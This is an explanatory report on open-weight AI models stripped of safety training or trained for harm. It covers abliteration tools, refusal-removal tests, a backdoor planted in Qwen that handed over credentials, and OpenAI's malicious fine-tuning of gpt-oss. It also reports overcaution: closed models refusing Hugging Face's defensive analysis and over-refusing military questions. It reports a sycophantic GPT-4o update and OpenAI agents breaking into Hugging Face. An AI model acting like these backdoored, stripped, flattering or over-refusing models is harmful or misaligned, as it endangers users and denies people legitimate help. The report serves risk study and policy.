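# Risks from open-weight AI models released without safety training or trained for malicious goals

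## What open-weight models are and why their release might be dangerous

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and change it. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but most of their developers do not release the training data or training code, and some attach licences that restrict use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from models that nobody outside the company can access to models released with all their data and code.

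Publishing weights has several benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but once its weights are published, universities, small firms and poorer countries can use it without paying for the training. They can adapt it to a minority language, or use it on medical records that must stay on site. Some safety research, including much of the work on what happens inside a model, needs direct access to the weights. Companies can also save money. The bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that open release lets more people decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for a model, but cautions that several kinds of research also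 need the training data. Bengio and colleagues think that benefits like these may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous, but the decision is harder for stronger models.

### Weights, pretraining and safety training

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how much the first unit's output counts in the second's calculation. A large model has billions of weights, which together hold what the model has learned. They are stored in a file, which does nothing until a program loads it and runs the model on some text.

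Training sets a model's weights in two main phases. In pretraining, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model predicts the text badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned chemistry, programming and the style of fraudulent emails, among much else, and has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. In the second phase, post-training, the developer makes the model useful. People write good answers for it to imitate and rate the answers it gives, and further training adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

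Training a model to refuse requests leaves most of its knowledge intact. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026), an explainer for people in policy, describes refusal as a thin layer of behaviour over knowledge that is still in the weights. A model that refuses to explain how a poison works often still has the knowledge to do so. Because the second phase of training costs much less than the first, someone who has the weights can train the model a little further until it stops refusing, without repeating the first phase.

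### What a closed service can do and a file cannot

A developer that runs its own model can add protections that do not depend on the weights. It can filter requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and it can monitor for patterns of abuse across many conversations. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

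The developer of a closed model can also repair or withdraw it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this with OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the company had no way to reverse. That model has more than 3 million downloads a month.

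People who download a model choose whether to run it with filters. The developer cannot see their requests or ban them, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Hugging Face, the largest hosting site, and others like it can delete a model. This deters casual users but does not remove copies on other sites and private disks.

The difference between open-weight and closed models is one of degree. Many people run open-weight models on rented machines, and Kapoor and colleagues note that companies which specialise in hosting models know which ones their customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Closed models' safeguards can also be bypassed. Users word requests cleverly to get past a model's refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Tse, Galeev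 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can use this to override a closed model's safeguards. (The framework is by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.) But the operator of a closed service may notice such misuse and can respond to it.

### Three kinds of unsafe model

Some open-weight models never had safety training, because the developer published the base model or taught it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Others lost their safety training when someone fine-tuned the refusals away or removed them by editing the weights directly. Practitioners call models with weights edited in this way "abliterated". People have also trained models on harmful material to make them better at harmful tasks or more inclined to do them.

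As a trivial example, suppose a user asks for a forged doctor's note to get out of a school sports day. A model with working safety training would probably decline, while a model that never had the training or has lost it writes the note. If the user asks for a pancake recipe instead, both of the models without safety training give an ordinary one. A model trained for harm may include a cup of salt in the recipe, even though the user didn't ask for anything harmful.

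A model without refusals is dangerous when someone uses it for a bad purpose, but a model trained for harm can injure even well-meaning users, though not necessarily every time. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular signal, in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The firm needed only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the model ran inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex and encountered the signal, it handed over the project's credentials. Harmful training can also have wider effects than the trainer intended. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, technical update, November 2025) cites models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated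 subjects.

Stripped models are also easier for users to recognise than backdoored models, which look like any other model file. Most stripped models are labelled, because their makers want people to find them. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face advertise models as uncensored or free of safeguards.

### From model to agent

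A model by itself only produces text. A programmer can turn it into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding, that gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a command line and a place to keep notes. The model writes the next step, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result and writes another step. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops the program. With open weights, the model and its scaffolding can both run on a private machine, where only the owner can monitor them.

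What an agent does depends on the goal its user writes, which can be changed in a minute, and on the disposition that training has left in the weights, which affects every task. Suppose a user instructs an agent running on a stripped model to earn money. The weights contain no special leaning towards crime, but they also contain little that would stop the agent from committing fraud if that were the quickest route. In the Qwen experiment, the harm came from the weights, during ordinary coding work. These two sources of harm need different remedies, because better instructions will not remove a backdoor, and weights without a backdoor will not stop a user who wants to steal.

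### The argument for danger

Bengio and colleagues wrote their 2026 report with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It says policymakers need to secure the benefits of open-weight models while managing risks that closed models do not pose in the same form. Open weights help research and commerce, especially for people with few resources. But users can remove the safeguards more easily than those of closed models, outsiders can hardly monitor how the models are used, and "once released, model weights cannot be recalled." The report makes no policy recommendations, but says developers should evaluate the risks before releasing open weights, with tests that account for bad actors who fine-tune the model.

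That describes a hazard. The stronger conclusion, that releasing a capable open-weight model is dangerous on balance, depends on five premises:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. Users can remove built-in safeguards cheaply.
3. Released models are capable enough to cause serious harm.
4. Some people will give them harmful goals.
5. The harm exceeds what other tools already allow and what defenders gain from the same release.

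The cases in the following sections test these premises. Each premise needs some explanation first, except the one about recall, which follows from how files spread.

How easily safeguards can be removed depends on the model. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make the work onerous. Small models currently take little work. The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, whose study CBS News reports, says that free tools can remove their safeguards in minutes. On its scale of 0 to 100 for refusing terrorist requests, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 with its safety training and about 3 without it. Fine-tuning a model on innocent data can also weaken its safeguards by accident. Most users don't need to do the work themselves because, as Tse and colleagues stress, one skilled team can remove a model's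 safeguards and republish it for everybody else. Tse and colleagues think the largest models are harder to misuse because running or retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they expect the risk from these models to lie mainly with well-resourced groups.

Here, a model's capability means what it can do after a determined person has removed its refusals and trained it further. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess that worst case, and they cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its refusals intact and a copy without them widens as models grow. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Neither point establishes serious harm, because someone with a complete answer to a dangerous question would still have more to do before carrying out an attack. The terrorism benchmark,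 according to its makers, measures only whether the model supplies what the user requested, which may be of little use to someone who lacks the skill to act on it.

It seems obvious that some people will give models harmful goals, but it is much harder to establish how many do and for what purposes, because developers have no record of how their models are used on private machines. Tech Against Terrorism found one extremist chatbot and no other evidence of use by terrorists or extremist groups. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Models that escape human control altogether are a separate danger, which Tse and colleagues exclude from their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

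The last premise depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could meet it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The gaps did not make those six studies wrong, but the studies could not show on their own that open models had added to the danger.

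In the first of their two worked examples, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones as well. In the second, faked sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable because a fine-tuned open model let non-experts target a particular person, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and users could easily get round the guardrails. The judgement on software flaws, made in February 2024, assumed that defenders would still have better access to the best tools than attackers, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between them, so it may not hold for the models of 2026.

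According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus had formed by January 2025 that the open release of a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. Marginal risk can be negative, because open models can also help defenders. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the guardrails of leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack because they misclassified the analysis as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the investigation instead. The industry disagrees about whether open weights benefit defenders overall. More than 70 companies said in a public letter that open weights broaden defensive capability, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether they make safeguards easier to develop.

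Marginal risk is also too narrow a measure to settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not weigh benefits against risks, account for the downsides of keeping a model closed, or cover dangers that nobody has yet thought of. Bengio and colleagues add that each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so a series of models can each add an acceptable amount of risk while the total grows substantially.

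## Downloadable models that do not refuse harmful requests

In September 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, as a free download, along with a version that could follow instructions. Mistral said this second version had no moderation mechanisms, and hoped that users would help it develop suitable guardrails. The model answered many requests that ChatGPT refused, and it was small enough to run on a good home computer.

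Hobbyists had already spent some months fine-tuning other companies' models, first Meta's Llama and soon Mistral's, to answer without refusing, and they published the results as "uncensored" models. Eric Hartford, a programmer who made some of the best known, explained his reasons in May 2023. Most models of the day had standards for acceptable answers that came from ChatGPT. He thought these reflected American culture and that people elsewhere might want different ones. He also objected that refusals got in the way of harmless work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. He argued that curiosity about dangerous subjects is legal, and he felt a program on his own computer should do what he told it to. He also thought a developer who wants a model with different rules does better to start from one that has none.

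Abliteration, which edits the weights directly, followed in 2024. At first it took an expert, but in 2025 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates the editing. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that Heretic's page on the code-sharing site GitHub had 17,800 "stars" (users' bookmarks) by April 2026, most of them added since February.

### Why a model still works without its refusals

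Safety training covers many dangerous subjects, but models do not seem to learn a separate refusal for each. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that in each of 13 open-weight chat models, refusals on very different subjects depended on a single pattern of activity inside the network. When the researchers suppressed this pattern, the models answered requests they would otherwise have refused. Knowledge of chemistry or programming does not depend on the pattern, so most of it remains.

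It may also explain why strict safety training gives so little protection. Alice, an AI security company that Orr co-founded, used Heretic on six models. One of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, went from refusing every harmful request to answering every one. Other kinds of tampering also work. Researchers in Waterloo and at the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tried, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

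Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, writes that models stripped of their refusals can perform measurably worse than the originals and behave differently in other ways, and that the results are uncertain for the largest models. Abliteration does not add skills, whereas malicious fine-tuning may make a model better at harmful tasks than it was before.

### Counting the models

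Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News. In a talk published as *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), the researcher Stephen Casper told an audience how to find about 7,000 models with two search words. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker instead counted models by the labels attached to them in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

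| Date | Models on Hugging Face | Basis of the count | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | about 600 | abliterated models | WXXI News |
| November 2025 | about 7,000 | searches for "uncensored" or "abliterated" | Casper |
| May 2026 | over 6,000 | abliterated models | WXXI News |
| July 2026 | over 6,500 | tags meaning abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" | Stokel-Walker |
| October 2026 | over 8,000 | search for "abliterated" | CBS News |

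These figures come from different counting methods. A search counts repositories with the word in their name, while a tag count includes only those whose uploaders chose to add the label. Casper's count is higher than one made eight months later with an extra label, but that does not show that the number fell. Only the two NPR figures look comparable, and they suggest tenfold growth in about two years.

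The number of distinct models is smaller than any of these counts suggests. People often publish the same altered model in several compressed sizes to suit different computers, and each size can have its own repository. But the counts also leave out models whose labels don't show that they were altered, and copies on other sites.

Download counts are even harder to interpret. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with Heretic and that these had been downloaded 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the report, attributes both figures to him. The count rises when someone tries a model for five minutes and deletes it, or when an automated system fetches the same file again. It rises by only one when a company downloads a model and serves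 it to thousands of customers. There is therefore no sound way to estimate the number of users from the number of downloads, let alone the number of criminal users.

ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, a Spanish-language article on Tech Against Terrorism's work, reports that an abliterated version of a new model took more than 24 days on average to appear online in 2024 and under three days by October 2026. Weidmann says he removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A developer that publishes weights should therefore expect a version without refusals within a week.

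### What stripped models answer

For its May 2026 report, the Financial Times used Heretic to alter Meta's Llama 3.3, which took less than ten minutes and needed no specialist hardware. The altered model gave the lethal dose of the poison ricin, which the original had refused to discuss. In tests the newspaper ran with Alice, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading chlorine gas in a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

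The tests show that the models no longer refused, but they are weaker evidence that the models are dangerous. Toxicology references already give the lethal dose of ricin, and a program meant to steal card details may not work. Google replied that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models and that it evaluates its own models before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not release models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

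Alice had run a more systematic test in April. It tested six models, before and after alteration, on 110 harmful prompts about biological and chemical weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and violent extremism. Orr reports that the originals consistently refused, while the altered models complied with 96% to 100% of the requests. Alice sells AI security services, so it has an interest in alarming results, but its findings agree with what others have found. The larger limitation is that the test counts a confident but useless recipe the same as a correct one.

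Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure usefulness as well. Hadley published the results of its pilot in July 2026. The organisation had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight and four closed. Two of the open-weight models had been altered to remove refusals. The testers sent each request once, as text, without trying to jailbreak the models. They worded each request in three ways: with a stated intention to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be a researcher. They graded nearly 2,500 answers and compared them with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time.

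The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The other 25 models also performed poorly. Across the whole sample, about a third of the answers gave real help with a weapon or a mass-casualty attack beyond what a search would return. Only 57% were full refusals, and in another 15% the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by agents and autonomous operations. Hadley suspects this is because developers built guardrails around the questions they expected.

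Models complied with 17% of requests that declared a harmful purpose, and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Only two of the 27 had lost their safety training, so at least 13 of those 15 still had it. Someone willing to lie and try several models can evidently get a good deal of help without using a model that has lost its safety training. Abliteration therefore adds less risk than a comparison between 17% and 100% compliance would suggest.

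Hadley calls the pilot's figures a lower bound because real users persist after a refusal. That is reasonable for models with guardrails, but the exact percentages are unreliable. ENTER.CO reports that when Tech Against Terrorism repeated the exercise in October with 134 models and more than 200 requests, claiming to be a researcher made an answer almost nine times as likely but succeeded in only 16.9% of attempts. The two runs used different models and requests, and their success rates are far apart, but in both, an unsupported claim to be a researcher made models more likely to answer.

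### Evidence of actual harm

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had also recorded more than 30 real cases in which AI gave operational help in a plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including ordinary chatbots with their safeguards in place, so they do not isolate the role of stripped models. The organisation's clearest case of extremist use of a stripped model is that of a neo-Nazi who used one to train his own chatbot and sold access for $14.88, a reference to neo-Nazi number codes, according to ENTER.CO.

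Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. WXXI News reports that someone in a chat room sympathetic to Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get around an AI's guardrails so it would make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. Both cases show interest, but neither establishes that a model helped anyone get closer to committing a crime.

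The evidence is stronger for ordinary crime. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes an earlier study of 212 real malicious services built on language models, which sold help with phishing emails, fraudulent websites and code for exploiting software flaws. The researchers identified eight underlying models and found that some services relied on uncensored ones. The worst documented harm comes from image generators, which offenders use to make child sexual abuse material. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats such material, as saying that offenders use this software because it works offline on their own devices, where there is little chance of moderation or detection.

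The small number of terrorist cases is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence of safety. Prosecutions come months or years after the conduct, and developers have no record of how a model is used on a private machine. Hadley also thinks that looking for one decisive answer from a model misses part of the danger. Over a long exchange, a model can correct mistakes, suggest reasons for choosing a target and treat a lonely person's project as serious. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that this worries him more than the information does. He has seen abliterated models respond enthusiastically to a plan to build a bomb.

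Hadley goes further and calls a frontier model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware close to an ideal terrorist technology, because it is cheap, simple, adaptable and unobserved. No current model has all these qualities. A model that runs cheaply on a laptop is much weaker than the best open-weight models, and Hadley acknowledges that the largest models are too big for an individual to run at home. A terrorist could rent a large model, but the supplier might notice the misuse.

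### The case for models without refusals

Abliteration.ai, a Palo Alto company founded in 2025, already sells access to open-weight models altered so that they do not refuse requests. In September 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3, a model by Z.AI, the Chinese company that helped write Tse and colleagues' risk framework. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* quotes Abliteration.ai's promise of AI that "doesn't say no". Customers do not receive the altered weights. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) explains that the company runs the model itself, so customers do not need a powerful computer.

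Abliteration.ai markets the model for simulating cyberattacks and testing AI agents. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company's co-founder, who goes by Devon, argues that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do and must move as fast as possible. The argument has some merit, since closed models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, which publicises the dangers of models without guardrails, accepts that they help with security research and with catching criminals. Hunter adds that police could use such a model to simulate a terrorist attack.

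Military suppliers make the same complaint. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training makes models refuse many legitimate military questions about violence, terrorism and weapons, which soldiers may need answered quickly and in dangerous situations. Toxicologists and crime novelists could face a milder version of the same problem.

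Over-refusal is a good reason to change what a model refuses, but fixing it does not require a model that refuses nothing. An army, for example, does not need a model that will write stories about child abuse. Some security companies told TechCrunch that they prefer to fine-tune existing models for their work, according to SC Media's summary of the report. That takes more effort than downloading an abliterated model, and a small team may not have the resources. A service that checked its customers' identities would meet much of such a team's need. Abliteration.ai lets customers add their own moderation and says it is working on preventing violence, but SC Media reports that it has not yet introduced robust identity checks. The company also promises, in *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, to keep no record of what customers ask or receive. This protects the confidential information of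 hospitals and law firms, but it also prevents the company from looking for patterns of abuse.

Privacy is an argument for open weights in general. Someone who wants to discuss an illness or a legal problem without a company seeing the conversation can use an ordinary open-weight model on a laptop. They would need a model without refusals only if the ordinary one refused to discuss the subject.

Weidmann defends Heretic on the grounds of free inquiry and the distribution of power. He told NPR that a model is a tool for retrieving and processing information, much like a search engine, and that a handful of companies now decide what is acceptable for everyone else. He fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Hadley replies that, unlike a search engine, a model gathers scattered information, adds technical detail and coaches the user,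 and his pilot found answers that went beyond what searching could produce. His findings are evidence against the claim that models offer nothing new, but they don't bear on Weidmann's concern about who decides. That concern, however, is a better argument for having many models with different rules than for removing the rules on nerve agents, which few people outside those companies want to abolish either.

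### What Hugging Face allows

In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face introduced a content policy that emphasizes consent. The company says it prefers users and authors to settle conflicts together and intervenes only when necessary. Anyone can report a model, which opens a public discussion. Hugging Face lists milder steps than deletion for flagged models, such as making them less visible, restricting access or asking the owner to make them private.

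Hugging Face's content policy bans content designed to damage or break into systems, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Another clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, requires people to take appropriate steps before uploading a model to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material". ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, labels this a duty on Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. Hugging Face can remove content and close accounts, and it reserves the right to act on cases outside its listed categories.

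None of these clauses clearly bans a model for lacking refusals. A model that its maker advertises for cyberattacks clearly breaks the rule on malicious code. It is harder to say whether a general-purpose abliterated model does, since it will write malware on request but also do harmless tasks. A broad reading of the rule would ban thousands of models, while a narrow one would ban only those whose makers state a criminal purpose.

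In practice the narrow reading seems to prevail. Stokel-Walker reported in the newsletter *Transformer* in November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. He questioned how the company was applying its policy to uncensored models, and thought the issue had become more pressing with Nvidia's purchase of the company. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks, warned at a conference that month that nearly frontier-level ability was now available without guardrails to anyone, whatever their intentions.

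Enforcement has also been patchy where the policy is clear, as in its ban on sexual images of people who have not consented. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face hosted thousands of models for making images of real people, many apparently meant for sexual images, and Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found them still there more than a week later. A year later the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine popular image-editing tools on the site with an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven undressed her on request. AI Forensics then put up its own image-editing tool, which recorded requests but produced no pictures. Within a week people had sent it 1,081 requests, 73% of them sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual ones targeted a minor, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.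 Only 3% of the tools that AI Forensics audited checked their output.

Those tools ran on Hugging Face's own service, where the company could have monitored them. It has less control over models that people download. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to track the spread of abliterated models as a national-security concern, and legislators are considering what duties hosts should have. Even if Hugging Face deleted every abliterated model, the original models would remain available. Weidmann is already working to keep Heretic available in case the platforms start removing abliterated models.

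## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss trained to do harm

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models that anyone may use and change with few restrictions. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Before the release, OpenAI researchers trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could and compared them with existing models.

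Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argued that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will alter it first. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers at least 96% of the time in every category of the company's standard test. OpenAI also found that after some further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and was still about as good at general science questions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that hundreds of abliterated copies, which are altered to remove refusals, have appeared since the release.

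OpenAI judges severe dangers by its Preparedness Framework, which covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in making a known biological threat. The company wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI didn't train a version for self-improvement, because the model was far from High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

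### The altered versions and their rivals

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, access to specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They took this attacker's role, using the system with which OpenAI trains its own reasoning models, and made three versions of gpt-oss. The first no longer refused requests. The second was trained further to be as capable as possible in biology, and could search the web. The third was trained to be as capable as possible at breaking into computer systems.

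The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below High in both fields. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals. The open-weight models were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The researchers did not fine-tune these models or give them a web browser, but did use jailbreaks to get past refusals.

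OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions about know-how that people usually learn in a laboratory or from colleagues. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find mistakes in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench tests the same skill on procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that are not available online. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves and serve as proxies for skills an attacker would need. Gryphon Free Response was the only test on which the released model often refused to answer.

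### Results in biology

The table shows the main scores in per cent, as given in Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a summary of the study. OpenAI calculated the expert figures, but not in the same way for every test.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b as released | Refusals removed | Biology version | Best open-weight rival | o3 | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
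| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (R1-0528) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 (R1-0528) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

Removing the refusals made by far the largest difference, raising the Gryphon score from zero to 62.5. Web browsing then accounted for nearly all of the gain on Tacit Knowledge. The extra biology training added only 0.3 to 4.6 points to each score. This suggests that someone with an abliterated copy and a web browser could get most of the ability OpenAI's researchers achieved, without their budget.

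The model remained poor at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had given it extra practice at this. The weakness matters because experiments often fail, and a novice who can't work out why may never get a result. Several models scored more than three times the expert estimate on Gryphon, but these scores are harder to interpret because a good written answer does not show that a reader could carry out the work.

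The biology version was about level with o3 on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon Free Response, and well behind it on the two tests of laboratory procedures, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. The paper's text puts it one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge, while the table and the model card put o3 first, but the gap is too small to matter. It was also about level with the open-weight models on Tacit Knowledge, and Wallace and colleagues consider its lower Gryphon score within the margin of error. It did slightly better than R1-0528 on ProtocolQA and clearly better than all three open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench.

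SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests of biological knowledge. On average, the altered versions scored about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. The claim that gpt-oss fell below o3 therefore depends more on OpenAI's own tests than on SecureBio's question sets. But SecureBio also probed the models by hand and gave them longer tasks, and it judged overall that o3 was more reliable and went into greater depth.

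OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering its pretraining data for harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, and roughly halving the data from several biology sources. To see whether the halving had worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two performed about equally well in biology.

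Wallace and colleagues suggest that if halving the data made little difference, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. But they also list as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents might make the model more capable. The comparison only reduced the biological data, so it is weak evidence about filters that remove a dangerous subject thoroughly.

### Results in cybersecurity

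OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The altered model scored three percentage points below o3 on these, and its improvement over the original model was within the margin of error. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to plan and carry out a series of steps. None completed any of them without help.

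Removing refusals could not raise the scores, because the original model never refused these tasks. Web browsing also helped little. The altered model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and what it found helped only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that further training on cybersecurity changed little.

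A real attacker could try again whenever the model failed. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They think making that many attempts may be practical for a well-funded group using its own machines to search public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### From test scores to a release

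OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. The company also concluded that the model would not significantly advance open models in biology, because on most of the tests at least one of them already scored about as well. The case for release that follows from these findings has four steps:

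1. OpenAI's training gives a fair estimate of what an attacker could achieve.
2. The resulting model is no more capable than o3, and o3 is below High.
3. People can already download models that are almost as capable.
4. The release therefore adds little danger.

Wallace and colleagues say the decision to release gpt-oss depended on threat models, available safeguards and other considerations as well as their test scores. In the August 2025 paper, they wrote that the results had contributed to the decision. In the version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) say instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

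The estimate of the worst case could be too high or too low. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Eric Wallace calling it a rough "upper bound" on possible harms, and few criminals have anything like OpenAI's expertise. But the company's model card describes the cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds, because better supporting software could raise them. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were basic and they did no further pretraining. The weights will also remain available as training methods improve, so an attacker in 2027 may get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI could in 2025.

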